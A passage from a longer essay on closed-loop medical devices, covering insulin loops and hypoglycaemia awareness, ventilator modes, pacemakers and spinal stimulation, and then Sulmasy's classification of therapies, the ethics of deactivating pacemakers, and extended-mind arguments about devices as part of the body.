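An insulin-only pump leaves the body to raise glucose that has fallen too low. *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) describes the body's defences. The pancreas first stops releasing insulin, then releases glucagon. Next, the adrenal glands and sympathetic nerves release adrenaline and related signals. These responses make the liver produce glucose and also cause sweating, shaking and tingling, which warn the person to eat.

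People with type 1 diabetes have lost the first defence against low glucose, because injected insulin keeps acting when glucose falls. Early in the disease they also lose the glucagon response to low glucose, although glucagon still responds to other triggers such as amino acids. They still have adrenaline, but each episode of low glucose weakens the adrenaline response to the next. Eventually the response may begin only when glucose is so low that the brain is already malfunctioning. *Unconscious uncoupling*, a 2026 commentary, puts the start of this malfunction at about 54 mg/dL. Roughly a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, which means they notice few or no symptoms before their thinking suffers. Their risk of a severe episode is about six times higher.

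Adrenal tissue shrinks without ACTH, whereas the body's defence against low glucose weakens when low glucose triggers it repeatedly. A device that prevents low glucose might therefore restore this defence. In the 1990s, several groups showed that recovery was possible without automation. Fanelli and colleagues had patients meticulously avoid low glucose for three months, after which their warning symptoms and adrenaline response became stronger, and the gains lasted a year. The glucagon response recovered by only about a fifth, and people who had had diabetes for more than 15 years improved very little. Cranston and colleagues found similar improvements in symptoms and adrenaline after at least three weeks without a low reading. Dagogo-Jack and colleagues found that symptoms returned but the adrenaline response did not.

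These studies used the hypoglycaemic clamp. Researchers infuse insulin at a fixed rate and vary a glucose infusion to hold blood glucose at a chosen low level, then record hormones and symptoms. The clamp bypasses the usual treatment and applies the same disturbance each time, so it is the main part of a switch-off test.

Leelarathna, Little and colleagues (2013), in *Restoration of self-awareness of hypoglycemia in adults with long-standing type 1 diabetes*, used glucose clamps to test 18 adults who had lived with type 1 diabetes for an average of 35 years. For six months, all followed an education programme aimed at avoiding low glucose, using injections or a pump, with or without a continuous sensor. Afterwards, without being told their glucose level, they began to feel hypoglycaemic at 56 mg/dL instead of 47. Long-standing disease therefore does not rule out recovery. But the study had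 no comparison group without the programme, and none of the participants used a closed loop.

Three small clamp studies have tested hybrid closed loops in people with impaired awareness, and their results differ.

| Study | Design | Symptoms during the clamp | Adrenaline during the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burckhardt | 17 people, 8 weeks each on a closed loop and on a standard pump | Stronger after the closed loop | No difference |
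| Flatt | 10 people on a closed loop for 18 months, no control group | Stronger at 18 months but not at 6 | Nearly doubled |
| Australian trial | 9 people, 26 weeks on a closed loop or standard therapy | No significant change | No significant change |

*Impact of Hybrid Closed Loop Therapy on Hypoglycemia Awareness* (Burckhardt, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) reports the crossover study. Berry and colleagues suggest that adrenaline did not respond because the clamp held glucose at 50 mg/dL, which is milder than in some other studies, and because hormones may need more than eight weeks to recover.

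*Automated Insulin Delivery for Hypoglycemia Avoidance and Glucose Counterregulation* (Flatt et al., 2023) gives the most detailed account. Its participants had had diabetes for an average of 34 years. Their peak adrenaline rose from 199 pg/mL at the start to 332 after six months and 386 after 18, and severe episodes fell from a median of three per person per year to none. But the liver still did not increase its glucose production as it should. Instead, the rest of the body used less glucose during the clamp, probably because of the extra adrenaline. Adrenaline improved least in those who had had diabetes longest. The study had no control group, so some or all of the improvement could have come from 18 months of close attention rather than from the closed loop.

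The Australian trial, *Hybrid closed loop in adults with type 1 diabetes* (2025), had a control group, but only five of the nine people who completed it used the device. It found larger dopamine and growth hormone responses, which the paper describes as partial restoration. Berry and colleagues give more weight to the lack of significant change in adrenaline or symptoms. Nine people are too few to make either interpretation secure.

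Questionnaire results are more favourable but hard to interpret. The Gold score asks people whether they know when a hypoglycaemic episode is starting, and someone whose sensor sounds an alarm can truthfully answer yes without feeling any symptoms. The Clarke score asks about severe episodes, so it can improve because the pump has prevented them. In both cases, the patient may be safer while the device works but no better protected if the sensor fails.

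Impaired awareness of low blood sugar is still common among device users. Sherr (2024) surveyed 2,044 adults with type 1 diabetes, 953 of whom used automated insulin delivery. According to Berry and colleagues, about a third of respondents reported impaired awareness whatever technology they used, and 16.6% of those with automated delivery had had an episode of severe low blood sugar in the past year. A one-time survey cannot show that the devices failed to help, because people who have dangerous lows may be more likely to get a device.

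A larger trial, CLEAR, is under way and due to end in December 2027 (ISRCTN, 2024). Its investigators plan to enrol 324 adults with impaired awareness and at least ten years of diabetes, and to repeat the clamp after 12 and 24 months. An adrenaline rise of more than 125 pg/mL will count as an improvement, and the average change in Flatt's group exceeded this threshold. The investigators predict that an education programme with usual care will restore the body's responses more often than a closed loop alone. Participants who start on a closed loop stay on it throughout, so CLEAR will not show whether any recovery lasts after they stop using the device. None of the closed-loop studies above settles this either. Burckhardt's crossover comes closest, because some participants went back to a standard pump, but it was too small and too short.

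### Ventilators that impose a rhythm and ventilators that follow one

Breathing depends on a controller in the brainstem and on the muscles it drives, chiefly the diaphragm. The toy model combined the two in k_b, but a ventilator can affect them separately. In controlled ventilation, the machine sets the timing and size of every breath, the patient is often sedated, and the diaphragm may do almost nothing. In assisted ventilation, the patient's effort starts each breath and the machine adds to it.

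An idle diaphragm weakens quickly. In 2008, Levine and colleagues compared diaphragm samples from brain-dead organ donors, who had been on ventilators for 18 to 69 hours, with samples from patients ventilated for two or three hours during surgery. The donors' muscle fibres were roughly half the size in cross-section.

*Assisted mechanical ventilation promotes recovery of diaphragmatic thickness in critically ill patients* used ultrasound to follow 62 patients as they moved from controlled to assisted ventilation. Average diaphragm thickness fell from 1.84 mm to 1.49 mm under controlled ventilation, then rose to 1.75 mm under assisted ventilation, regaining about three quarters of the loss. Patients switched to assisted ventilation when they were well enough, so some of the recovery may reflect the end of their acute illness. Thickness is also only a rough guide to diaphragm strength.

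Modes of assisted ventilation differ in how closely they follow the patient. In pressure support, the patient triggers each breath and the ventilator supplies a preset pressure, however strong the patient's effort. Neurally adjusted ventilatory assist (NAVA) matches its help to the electrical activity of the diaphragm (Demoule, Clavel and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of neurally adjusted ventilatory assist and pressure support ventilation*). A stronger command from the brainstem therefore brings more help. NAVA in this way resembles an electric bicycle, the comparison Grasman and colleagues used for their proportional insulin pump.

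*Impact of prolonged assisted ventilation on diaphragmatic efficiency* compared NAVA with pressure support in something close to a full switch-off test. After at least 72 hours of controlled ventilation, 25 patients were randomly assigned to 48 hours of one or the other. At the start, after a day and after two days, researchers let them breathe for themselves and measured what the diaphragm achieved for a given amount of electrical activity. With NAVA, the air moved per microvolt rose from 27 to 62 ml, and the pressure generated against a blocked airway rose from 1 to 2.6 cmH₂O per microvolt. Neither changed with pressure support. The diaphragm was also more active under NAVA, so it probably recovered by working. *Neurally adjusted ventilatory assist mitigates ventilator-induced diaphragm injury in rabbits* (Shimatani, Shime and colleagues, 2019) found a protective effect in animals as well.

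Better muscle function does not necessarily get patients off the ventilator sooner. The PROMIZING trial compared pressure support with proportional-assist ventilation, a mode that estimates the patient's effort from airflow and supplies a set share of the work of breathing. The trial randomised 573 adults at 23 hospitals in seven countries, according to Sant Pau, a participating research institute in Barcelona. *Proportional-Assist Ventilation for Minimizing the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation* (Spadaro and Montanaro, 2025) reports no significant difference between the two modes in how long patients took to come off the ventilator.

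PROMIZING does not contradict the smaller study. It tested a different proportional mode, and patients in both groups triggered their own breaths, so it provides little evidence about the harm of an imposed rhythm. But it is evidence against the assumption that matching support more closely to the patient's effort speeds recovery by a clinically important amount.

### Pacemakers and the nerves of the heart

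The sympathetic and vagus nerves control how fast the heart's natural pacemaker, the sinus node, fires. The most common reasons for an artificial pacemaker are a failing sinus node and a block in the path that carries its signal to the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The two conditions leave very different amounts of this regulation intact.

When the path from the upper chambers to the ventricles is blocked but the sinus node is healthy, a dual-chamber pacemaker senses each beat of the upper chambers and, after a short delay, stimulates the ventricles. The node still sets the rate, and the nerves still control the node. If the patient runs or is frightened, the nerves speed up the node as usual and the device only relays the signal. Switching the device off brings back the effects of the block but doesn't change how the node is regulated.

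When the node itself is failing, the nerves may signal for a faster heartbeat without producing one. The device then has to set the rate, and many devices use an accelerometer to raise it when the body moves. This is feedforward control, because a faster heartbeat does not change the movement that the sensor measures. It works well enough for walking, but it misses demands that involve little movement, such as fever or an argument, and a bumpy car ride can raise the rate unnecessarily.

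Another design, which its manufacturer calls closed loop stimulation, measures electrical impedance inside the right ventricle during each beat. The impedance changes with how the muscle contracts, and sympathetic nerves make the muscle contract more forcefully. The pacemaker therefore detects a sympathetic signal that the failing node can no longer respond to. If the pacemaker raises the rate too far and blood pressure climbs, the blood pressure reflex reduces sympathetic activity, the heart contracts less forcefully and the pacemaker slows down. The patient's own reflex thus helps to correct the device, which does not happen when an accelerometer sets the rate.

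In small comparisons, these pacemakers raised the heart rate during mental arithmetic and similar stress, while accelerometer devices barely responded. There is weaker evidence that patients live better or longer as a result. Trials of rate-adaptive pacing have mostly measured exercise capacity, symptoms and hospital admissions, so they do not show whether years of either kind of pacing change how the nervous system controls the heart.

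Cardiologists can test the sinus node by silencing it briefly and reversibly. They pace the heart's upper chambers faster than the node's own rate, so that each incoming impulse resets the node before it can fire. When pacing stops, a healthy node usually resumes within about a second and a half, while a diseased one may take several seconds. The test can reveal how dependent the patient has become on pacing.

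In reflex fainting, the body's own reflex is the problem. Nerve signals slow or stop the heart and widen the blood vessels, so blood pressure collapses. Closed loop stimulation pacemakers work by opposing this response. The BIOSync trial (2021) implanted them in 128 people aged 40 or over whose hearts paused during a tilt test, and switched pacing on in half. Fainting recurred in 16% of those with pacing on and 53% of those with it off. Because the control group had no pacing at all, the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the sensor.

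### Blood pressure after spinal cord injury

An injury high in the spinal cord interrupts the blood pressure reflex. Receptors in the arteries still send signals to the brainstem, but the brainstem's signals no longer reach the sympathetic nerves that leave the cord below the injury. When the person sits up, blood drains into the legs and abdomen, the vessels don't tighten, and pressure falls, sometimes far enough to cause fainting.

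In 2021, Jordan Squair, Aaron Phillips, Grégoire Courtine and colleagues described a "neuroprosthetic baroreflex". Electrodes over the lower thoracic spinal cord stimulate the circuits that tighten blood vessels, and a controller adjusts the stimulation to keep measured blood pressure near a target. They developed the device in rats and monkeys, then tested it in one man with a cervical injury, and it stabilised his blood pressure. The device senses pressure and compares it with the target itself, but acts through the patient's own nerves and vessels. It restores control of blood pressure by replacing the brainstem's part of the reflex, which the injury still cuts off.

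Stimulation may also change what the spinal cord can do unaided. In 2018, Susan Harkema and colleagues reported on four people with long-standing cervical injuries who had months of daily stimulation. Afterward, their blood pressure held up better when they sat upright, even with the stimulator off. A switch-off test is meant to detect this kind of change, but the study was small and had no control group, and researchers, rather than a closed loop, chose the stimulation. No controlled trial has shown that a closed-loop blood pressure device leaves a lasting improvement after it stops.

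### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by the four relations from the toy model and adds what happens when the device or drug stops.

| Case | Relation while the device or drug acts | What remains when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term steroid drugs | Silencing | Reduced capacity, usually for weeks or months |
| Insulin loop soon after diagnosis | Unloading, inferred from how beta cells respond to glucose | No removal test; C-peptide declines much as it does without the loop |
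| Insulin loop and the adrenaline defence | Possibly supporting | Not established |
| Controlled ventilation | Silencing, mainly of the diaphragm | A thinner, weaker muscle that can partly recover |
| NAVA after controlled ventilation | Supporting | A more efficient diaphragm after two days |
| Pacemaker relaying a healthy sinus node | Supporting | The block returns; the node's regulation is intact |
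| Pacing faster than the sinus node | Silencing | A pause, then the node resumes |
| Pacing for reflex fainting | Opposing | The risk of fainting returns |
| Spinal stimulation for blood pressure | None of the four, because the injury has already disconnected the controller | Some improvement in four people, uncontrolled |

One device can appear in more than one row because it can affect more than one of the body's controllers. An insulin pump takes over work from the beta cells and may also rest the adrenaline response to low glucose. Whether less work harms a tissue depends on what keeps that tissue healthy. The adrenal cortex needs ACTH and the diaphragm needs to contract, so both waste when an outside supply leaves them idle. Repeated low glucose weakens the adrenaline response, which can recover when the lows stop. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the beta cells, and neither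 rest nor work appears to prevent this.

The quality of the evidence also depends on what clinicians want the device to do. Intensive care teams want patients off the ventilator, so they routinely interrupt its support to see how well the patient breathes without it. Automated insulin delivery is meant to continue for life, and stopping insulin altogether would endanger the patient, so there is no equivalent routine test. Returning volunteers to ordinary injections for a few months and repeating the clamp would be safer, but some would have more episodes of low glucose, which weaken the defence being studied.

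## Regulating, substituting and replacing

Researchers switch a device off to find out what the body can still do without it. Some patients want their device switched off permanently, because it is prolonging their dying or because they no longer want to live. Doctors who would take a dying patient off a ventilator may hesitate to turn off an implanted heart device. When Goldstein and colleagues interviewed cardiologists and patients about implanted defibrillators, both groups often mentioned that the device was inside the body, as if that made it different.

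Sulmasy (2007), in *Within You / Without You*, asked what would make a device part of the patient. He answered with a classification of treatments that applies equally well to closed-loop devices that nobody is considering switching off.

### Regulative and constitutive therapy

Sulmasy begins by distinguishing two ways of restoring a patient. Regulative therapy helps the body return to its own equilibrium, as a drug for fever does. Constitutive therapy takes over a function the body can no longer perform, as insulin does in type 1 diabetes.

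An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. After a successful shock, the heart resumes its normal rhythm without the device supplying the heartbeat, so Sulmasy counts the ICD as regulative. A pacemaker is constitutive because it supplies a signal that the patient's heart fails to produce or conduct. Many ICDs can also pace, and a clinician can turn off the shocks and leave the pacing on. It therefore makes more sense to classify each function separately than to classify the device as a whole.

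The share of a bodily function that a constitutive therapy takes over can change while the device stays the same, as with the proportional insulin pump that Grasman and colleagues modelled.

### Why it matters whether a device is part of the patient

Sulmasy's question comes from a medical ethics that forbids doctors to kill but lets them stop treatment. He defines killing as creating a new, lethal and non-therapeutic condition in someone in order to cause their death. Allowing to die means removing, or not starting, a treatment for a fatal disease the patient already has. Sulmasy and Courtois (2019), in *Why the Common-Sense Distinction between Killing and Allowing-to-Die Is So Easy*, recognise only two exceptions to the ban on killing, self-defence and the defence of innocent victims, and neither arises in medicine. For them, much depends on whether an act is classified as killing or allowing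 to die.

Turning off a pacemaker normally counts as allowing the patient to die, because the patient dies of the heart block they had before receiving the device. But if the pacemaker has become part of the patient, their body has a working conduction system again, and turning the device off creates a new lethal condition, much as injecting potassium chloride does when it stops a healthy heart.

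Sulmasy argues that several simpler tests fail to separate the treatments doctors may stop from those they may not. An ICD acts only intermittently, but so does haemodialysis, which doctors may stop when it becomes too burdensome. Length of use is not a reliable test either. If a man who has depended on a ventilator for 30 years since catching polio asks to stop, people may be readier to accept his request than if he had asked after a week. Location inside the body also fails as a test. A hormone implant for prostate cancer is under the skin, and a surgeon should remove it if the patient finds the side effects intolerable. A skin graft is on the surface, yet most surgeons would refuse to remove it from a burn patient, who would die of infection. Even a constitutive role is not enough, since ventilators have that role and doctors regularly withdraw them.

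### Substitutive and replacement therapy

Sulmasy therefore divides constitutive therapies again. A substitutive therapy supplies the missing function from outside the unity of the organism. A replacement therapy joins that unity and becomes part of the patient's restored physiology. His main criterion for a replacement is that it provides the lost function in more or less the way the patient's body did when healthy.

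He adds six signs that suggest a replacement:

1. It responds to changes in the organism or its environment.
2. It can grow and repair itself.
3. It needs no outside energy or supplies.
4. It needs no outside control by an expert.
5. It is immunologically compatible with the patient.
6. It is physically integrated into the body.

His ideal case of replacement is a well-functioning organ from an identical twin. He presents all this as a provisional hypothesis and a matter of degree. In his view, the more clearly a treatment is a replacement, the harder it is to justify withdrawing it.

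In peritoneal dialysis, fluid runs into the abdomen, draws waste out of the blood through the abdominal lining and drains away. Although this happens inside the patient, Sulmasy calls it substitutive under this criterion because a healthy body does not clear waste that way. A transplanted kidney is a replacement because it does the job as the old kidneys did. He applies the same distinction to diabetes treatment. He would let a patient who is dying of cancer stop insulin injections if the needles and finger-pricks had become too much. But if the same patient had received a transplant of islets, the clusters of pancreatic cells that include the beta cells, he would object to "stopping" the treatment with streptozocin, a drug that poisons them. He sees no ethical difference between that and poisoning a healthy person's islets.

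The insulin comparison, though, changes both the treatment and how it ends. A patient stops injections by not taking them, while destroying islets takes a poison. A fairer comparison would be with an islet recipient who stops taking anti-rejection drugs. The immune system destroys the graft and diabetes returns, but few doctors would say that anyone had killed the patient. Sulmasy's burn patient, who asks surgeons to remove her graft because she is tired of anti-rejection medication, could also simply stop taking it. Withdrawing treatment can therefore end even a replacement, and some of the horror at the streptozocin case may come from the poison rather than from what it destroys.

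### Two current devices against the criteria

The ratings below apply Sulmasy's criteria to a hybrid insulin system such as the Omnipod 5 and to an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease. Sulmasy did not make these ratings himself. He wrote before automated insulin delivery reached the market, and he did not discuss brain stimulation. Some of the intermediate ratings are debatable.

| Criterion | Automated insulin system | Adaptive brain stimulator |
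|---|---|---|
| Supplies the lost function in the healthy way | Partly: insulin follows glucose, but it enters under the skin, and the user announces meals | No: it alters the activity of a brain circuit and does not do the work of the lost cells |
| Responds to changes | Yes, every five minutes | Yes, to beta power |
| Grows and repairs itself | No | No |
| Needs no outside energy or supplies | No: insulin, sensors, pumps and power | No: a battery that someone must recharge or replace |
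| Needs no expert control | Partly: the user runs it from day to day, within limits set by clinic and manufacturer | No: a clinician sets the thresholds and current limits |
| Immunologically compatible | Largely: no anti-rejection drugs, but skin reactions occur | Largely: no anti-rejection drugs, though scar tissue forms around the electrodes |
| Physically integrated | Barely: a fine sensor and a tube pass through the skin | Yes: all of the stimulating hardware is implanted |

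In 2007, responsiveness helped to distinguish an islet graft, which releases more insulin as glucose rises, from a fixed injection, but it cannot distinguish closed-loop devices from one another, because they all respond to what they measure. An ICD, which Sulmasy regards as plainly distinct from the self, does this, as does a machine that cools a patient to a set temperature.

An algorithm can adapt without being able to repair itself. If the tube under the skin kinks, glucose rises and the algorithm may order more insulin, but the tube stays kinked until the patient replaces it. The Omnipod 5's pump lasts about three days, and someone has to make, ship and pay for the next one. Implants last longer but still depend on people to maintain and replace them. *What pacemakers can teach us about the ethics of maintaining artificial organs* (Hutchison and Sparrow, 2016) uses the history of the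 pacemaker to survey the ethical problems that servicing future artificial organs will raise. Better control algorithms would not enable a device to repair itself or remove its need for supplies. Living cells engineered to sense glucose and release insulin might show nearly every sign, even though a person had designed their control rule.

Whether a device meets the main criterion also depends on how finely one describes the function. Described loosely, an insulin system does what beta cells do, detecting high glucose and releasing insulin. But the pancreas also sends its insulin to the liver first, releases glucagon and responds to meals without anyone announcing them. Sulmasy's "more or less" leaves open how much of this detail should count. Even on the loose description, "substitutive" is the better label, because the system needs outside supplies and cannot repair itself.

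The brain stimulator may not reach this second stage. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that movement depends on. The stimulator does not supply dopamine or reproduce the signalling of the lost cells. It pushes a disturbed circuit towards activity that permits movement, so it seems regulative. Parkinson's symptoms return when stimulation stops, whereas an ICD leaves the body regulating itself after a shock. This need for continued treatment may not disqualify the stimulator as regulative, because Sulmasy counts drugs for abnormal heart rhythms as regulative, and many patients have to keep taking those. If the stimulator is regulative, it cannot count as "self" under his rule that regulative treatments never do, however deep in the brain the electrodes lie.

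### Biofixtures and Jansen's rules

Two earlier attempts to draw the boundary give different results. The first, Paola and Walker's *Deactivating the Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (2000), considers whether doctors may infer from a family's refusal of resuscitation for a dying patient that they should also turn off the patient's ICD. Paola and Walker thought the answer depended partly on what kind of thing an implanted device is. They borrowed from property law, where a fixture is an object, such as a fitted bath, attached to land or a building in a way that makes it count as part of the property. A "biofixture" is a technology that has become part of a person in a similar way. According to Sulmasy, they considered a transplanted heart a true biofixture and an ICD only partly one, so they accepted turning the ICD off.

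Under Jansen's three rules of thumb, there is more reason to count a treatment as part of the patient if it is inside the body, has been there for a long time and has what Sulmasy would call a constitutive role. Sulmasy doubts that his counterexamples would trouble her, because she does not present any of the rules as decisive. They disagree about how much precision to expect. In *Hastening death and the boundaries of the self* (2006), Jansen discusses a request to turn off a pacemaker to hasten death. She argues that concepts and social conventions largely fix where a self ends, and that where they do not settle the matter, there may be no right answer. Sulmasy agrees that a bright line is unlikely but thinks that one can get closer to it.

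Jansen's rules produce odd results for the two devices in the table. The brain stimulator does well on location and duration, but it is doubtful whether its role is constitutive. The insulin system has a constitutive role but sits mostly outside the body. Its duration depends on what one counts, since each pump stays on for days, while the loop of sensor, algorithm and pump may run for decades. The stimulator therefore fits the rules better, although Sulmasy's scheme probably excludes it at the outset.

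### The dispute over cardiac devices

In May 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, issued a consensus statement on managing implanted cardiac devices when patients are near death or ask for deactivation. Five other organisations, including the American Heart Association, helped develop it (Hamel, 2010, *Implantable Cardiac Devices at Life's End*). The statement describes replacement therapies as independent of external energy and expert control, two features that Sulmasy treats as suggestive signs rather than defining ones. Zellner, Aulisio and Lewis had made a stronger claim in 2009, arguing that a replacement *must* be able to grow and repair itself, and that pacemakers do not qualify because they need batteries and are subject to recalls. Both passages appear in the notes to Gipe's *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures* (2021).

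Strict criteria exclude too much. Most transplanted hearts would not count as replacements either, because the recipients need anti-rejection drugs for life and specialists to manage them. If the signs are only suggestive, pacemakers do rather well. Some critics point out that a pacemaker is more compatible with the patient's immune system than a donor heart is. It may also be more responsive. Surgeons cut the nerves to a donor heart, so at first it speeds up only slowly, as adrenaline reaches it through the blood, whereas a pacemaker that relays signals from a healthy sinus node follows the patient's nerves beat by beat. The donor heart still has the advantage on Sulmasy's main criterion, because it is living muscle that pumps as the old heart did, and counting the signs adds little to that criterion.

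Gipe draws the conclusion that Sulmasy resists, arguing that a pacemaker is a biofixture and that turning it off in a highly dependent patient near death is closer to active euthanasia than to an ordinary withdrawal of treatment. Her later commentary, *Responding to a Non-Imminently Dying Patient’s Request for Pacemaker Deactivation* (Gipe, 2024), lists the features that support this view. The device performs a function that the body has lost, is fully internal and meant to stay, and is usually so little trouble that patients may forget about it. Forgetting a device seems a weak sign that it is part of someone, since people also forget they are wearing contact lenses. But the lack of burden still matters, because doctors commonly justify stopping a treatment by the burden this relieves, and turning off a pacemaker that the patient doesn't notice relieves little.

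In a 2019 debate in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, Sulmasy and Courtois argued in *Unlike Diamonds, Defibrillators Aren’t Forever* that deactivating an implanted cardiac device is sometimes ethical, and Huddle argued in *Reply to Sulmasy/Courtois* that it is sometimes unethical. Huddle's position does not depend on the device being part of the patient. In 2012 he and Amos Bailey had agreed with Sulmasy that a pacemaker is not part of the self, but argued that the right to refuse treatment covers only treatment that a doctor is still giving. They considered a permanent pacemaker more like a finished operation, whose effects a patient cannot demand that a doctor reverse.

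By this argument, each step towards full automation of a closed-loop device would weaken the patient's claim to have a doctor turn it off, because a device that needs less from anyone is more like a finished treatment. Someone using a hybrid insulin system, who fits a new pump every few days, can end treatment by not fitting the next one. Someone with a fully implanted, self-running version would need a doctor's help and might not be entitled to it, even though both patients have the same disease and want to stop treatment.

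Huddle also has to explain why surgeons may remove other implants that patients rely on. In a passage that Sulmasy and Courtois quote, he says that deep brain stimulators also sustain life, if less immediately, and that patients and doctors may remove one when they would rather be rid of its burdens than keep its benefits. In return, he asks Sulmasy about a hypothetical total artificial heart that needs no outside power or adjustment by doctors, and so might count as a replacement. He asks whether removing it would be killing if it became incurably infected and no other heart was available.

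### A patient whose doctors had made her dependent

*But I Have a Pacer* (Tracy, Rhodes and Goldstein, 2024) describes a patient who doesn't fit comfortably into any of these classifications. An 86-year-old woman had a pacemaker for atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. She still had symptoms, so doctors destroyed her atrioventricular node, the tissue that carries the signal to the lower chambers. This relieved her symptoms but left her dependent on the pacemaker. Some months later she developed memory loss, and doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. She had nursed her husband until he died of dementia, and she asked for the pacemaker to be turned off so that she would not live through the same decline.

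Her doctors agreed unanimously that she was capable of deciding to have her pacemaker turned off, but they refused to do it. She then tried to stop eating and drinking. Because of her dementia, she kept forgetting why and asked for food several times a day, and her children had to remind her. A second hospital agreed to her request after its ethics committee voted unanimously in favour. With the pacemaker off, her heart beat 34 times a minute. At first she could still eat and walk, but she grew breathless and less responsive, and died nine days later.

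Sulmasy's definition of allowing to die requires a fatal disease that the patient already has. The heart block existed before the deactivation, but doctors had created it as part of a treatment that only made sense with a pacemaker. Turning off the device left her with the half of the treatment that was lethal on its own, rather than returning her to the state she would have been in without treatment. Yet this does not look like killing by his definition either, because the doctors who caused the block meant to help her, not to end her life. Sulmasy would also have difficulty with the purpose of the deactivation, because the allowing to die that he regards as traditionally permissible aims to stop a treatment, not to make the patient dead, and the pacemaker itself was not troubling her.

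Tracy and colleagues see no need for a special category. They regard pacemakers as life-sustaining treatment, like dialysis or a ventilator, and hold that a capable patient decides when such treatment has become a harm, even if death is not near. Gipe also supports the second hospital, but thinks the first hospital's unease may have had a real moral basis. In her view, the deactivation may have been closer to medical aid in dying, in which a doctor helps a patient to end their life. She argues that it was still right, because the woman had already tried to stop eating, which showed how firm her wishes were and would have meant a slower, harder death. Since few Americans have access to aid in dying, Gipe accepts that doctors may sometimes offer something equivalent under the name of withdrawing treatment. This position is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks patients and staff should know which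 of the two they are agreeing to. *The Moral Significance of Biofixtures* (2025), a later version of her commentary, is more guarded than her 2021 claim, referring to "reasonable grounds" for the comparison.

For Sulmasy, deciding that a device is part of the patient would nearly settle whether a doctor may turn it off. Gipe thinks a pacemaker is part of the patient but would still turn it off. One can accept Sulmasy's account of what makes something a replacement without accepting his ethics of killing, and only the account of replacement is relevant to most closed loops.

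### What "replace" means

In Sulmasy's sense, a treatment can replace a part of the body without displacing it, though in everyday speech replacing something often means taking the old part out and putting a new one in. Surgeons usually leave a patient's failed kidneys where they are and place the new one lower in the abdomen. Transplanted islets generally go into the liver, while the pancreas stays in place. Conversely, a treatment can displace a working part of the body without becoming part of the patient.

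| Case | Does it remove or silence something that still works? | Class on Sulmasy's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney or islet transplant | Usually not | Replacement |
| ICD shock | No | Regulative |
| Insulin loop after the beta cells have gone | No | Substitutive |
| Controlled ventilation under deep sedation | Yes, the patient's own breathing | Substitutive |
| Pacemaker after destruction of the atrioventricular node | Yes, the heart's own conduction path | Probably substitutive |

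The two meanings of "replacement" have opposite implications for whether a device extends the body. Someone who worries that a machine will replace the body's own feedback means displacement, as when a ventilator suppresses the drive to breathe. In Sulmasy's sense, a replacement is the treatment that comes closest to becoming the patient's own. An insulin loop in established type 1 diabetes is a replacement in neither sense. It displaces no working beta cells, and it does not become part of the organism, at least if an organism's parts must maintain themselves as well as a kidney transplanted from a twin does. Some philosophers of biology dispute that condition, and if they are right, a device made of plastic and silicon could still belong to the system by which a patient regulates glucose.

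## The case that a device can extend the body's self-regulation

The word "cyborg" originally meant a person with a device that extends the body's automatic self-regulation. Clynes and Kline coined it in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), an article about keeping astronauts alive on long voyages. They thought taking the earth's atmosphere along in a sealed cabin was a poor plan, like a fish moving onto land with a little water around it. They preferred to adapt the astronaut, using drugs and devices that would work alongside the body's own controls without conscious effort.

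Clynes and Kline started from an existing capsule, small enough to implant under a rat's skin, that uses osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly for months. The capsule alone is open-loop, so they proposed adding a sensor and a controller. In their example, the device measures systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) and compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space. The difference controls the release of a drug that raises the pressure or one that widens the blood vessels. They also wanted a capsule that would inject protective drugs when a sensor detected radiation. This would be feedforward, because the drugs would not change the radiation level that the sensor measures.

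"Cyborgs and Space" argued that an astronaut who had to keep checking and adjusting things just to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine". The device it proposed was meant to take over this work and leave the person free to explore and think. People who have spent years calculating their own insulin doses have much the same complaint.

Clynes and Kline did not separate extension from replacement. Their blood pressure device would act alongside a reflex that still worked, and the two could work against each other if their targets differed. Altering the body's own reference value, which they also suggested, would avoid this conflict. But they also imagined a fuel cell that would replace the lungs' function and make breathing unnecessary. They admitted that the blood pressure loop assumed that someone knew the best pressure for each condition in space, where nobody had been in 1960.

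### From Otto's notebook to the insulin pump

Clynes and Kline assumed that an added device could become part of the astronaut's self-regulation. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) later argued for a similar idea about the mind. They describe two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

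Their general rule, which others call the parity principle, is that we should count a process outside the head as part of someone's thinking if we would count it as such inside the head. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, stress that the rule concerns what the process achieves, so the notebook does not have to work like a brain.

A similar argument about the body could run as follows:

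1. If living tissue sensed a patient's glucose and released insulin to match, we would count it as part of the patient's regulation of glucose.
2. An automated insulin system does the same job, at the level of detail that matters.
3. Whether something belongs to a patient's regulation depends on the job it does and how reliably it does it. Its material and its position inside or outside the skin are irrelevant.
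4. The insulin system is reliable enough.
5. Therefore it is part of the patient's regulation of glucose.

Few people would deny the first premise, since it describes a successful islet transplant. Clark and Chalmers offer some help with the fourth. They point out that Otto showers without his notebook and Inga loses access to her memories when she sleeps, so an occasional disconnection does not matter if the resource is there when needed. An insulin system can tolerate less interruption, because a person with no beta cells can become dangerously ill within hours of losing their insulin supply. The main dispute is over the second and third premises.

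The third premise is also incomplete, because a device might regulate glucose reliably without the regulation being the *patient's own*. Clark and Chalmers give four conditions that tie the notebook to Otto: he seldom acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts what he reads without question, and he consciously endorsed that information in the past. They were unsure whether the last condition was necessary.

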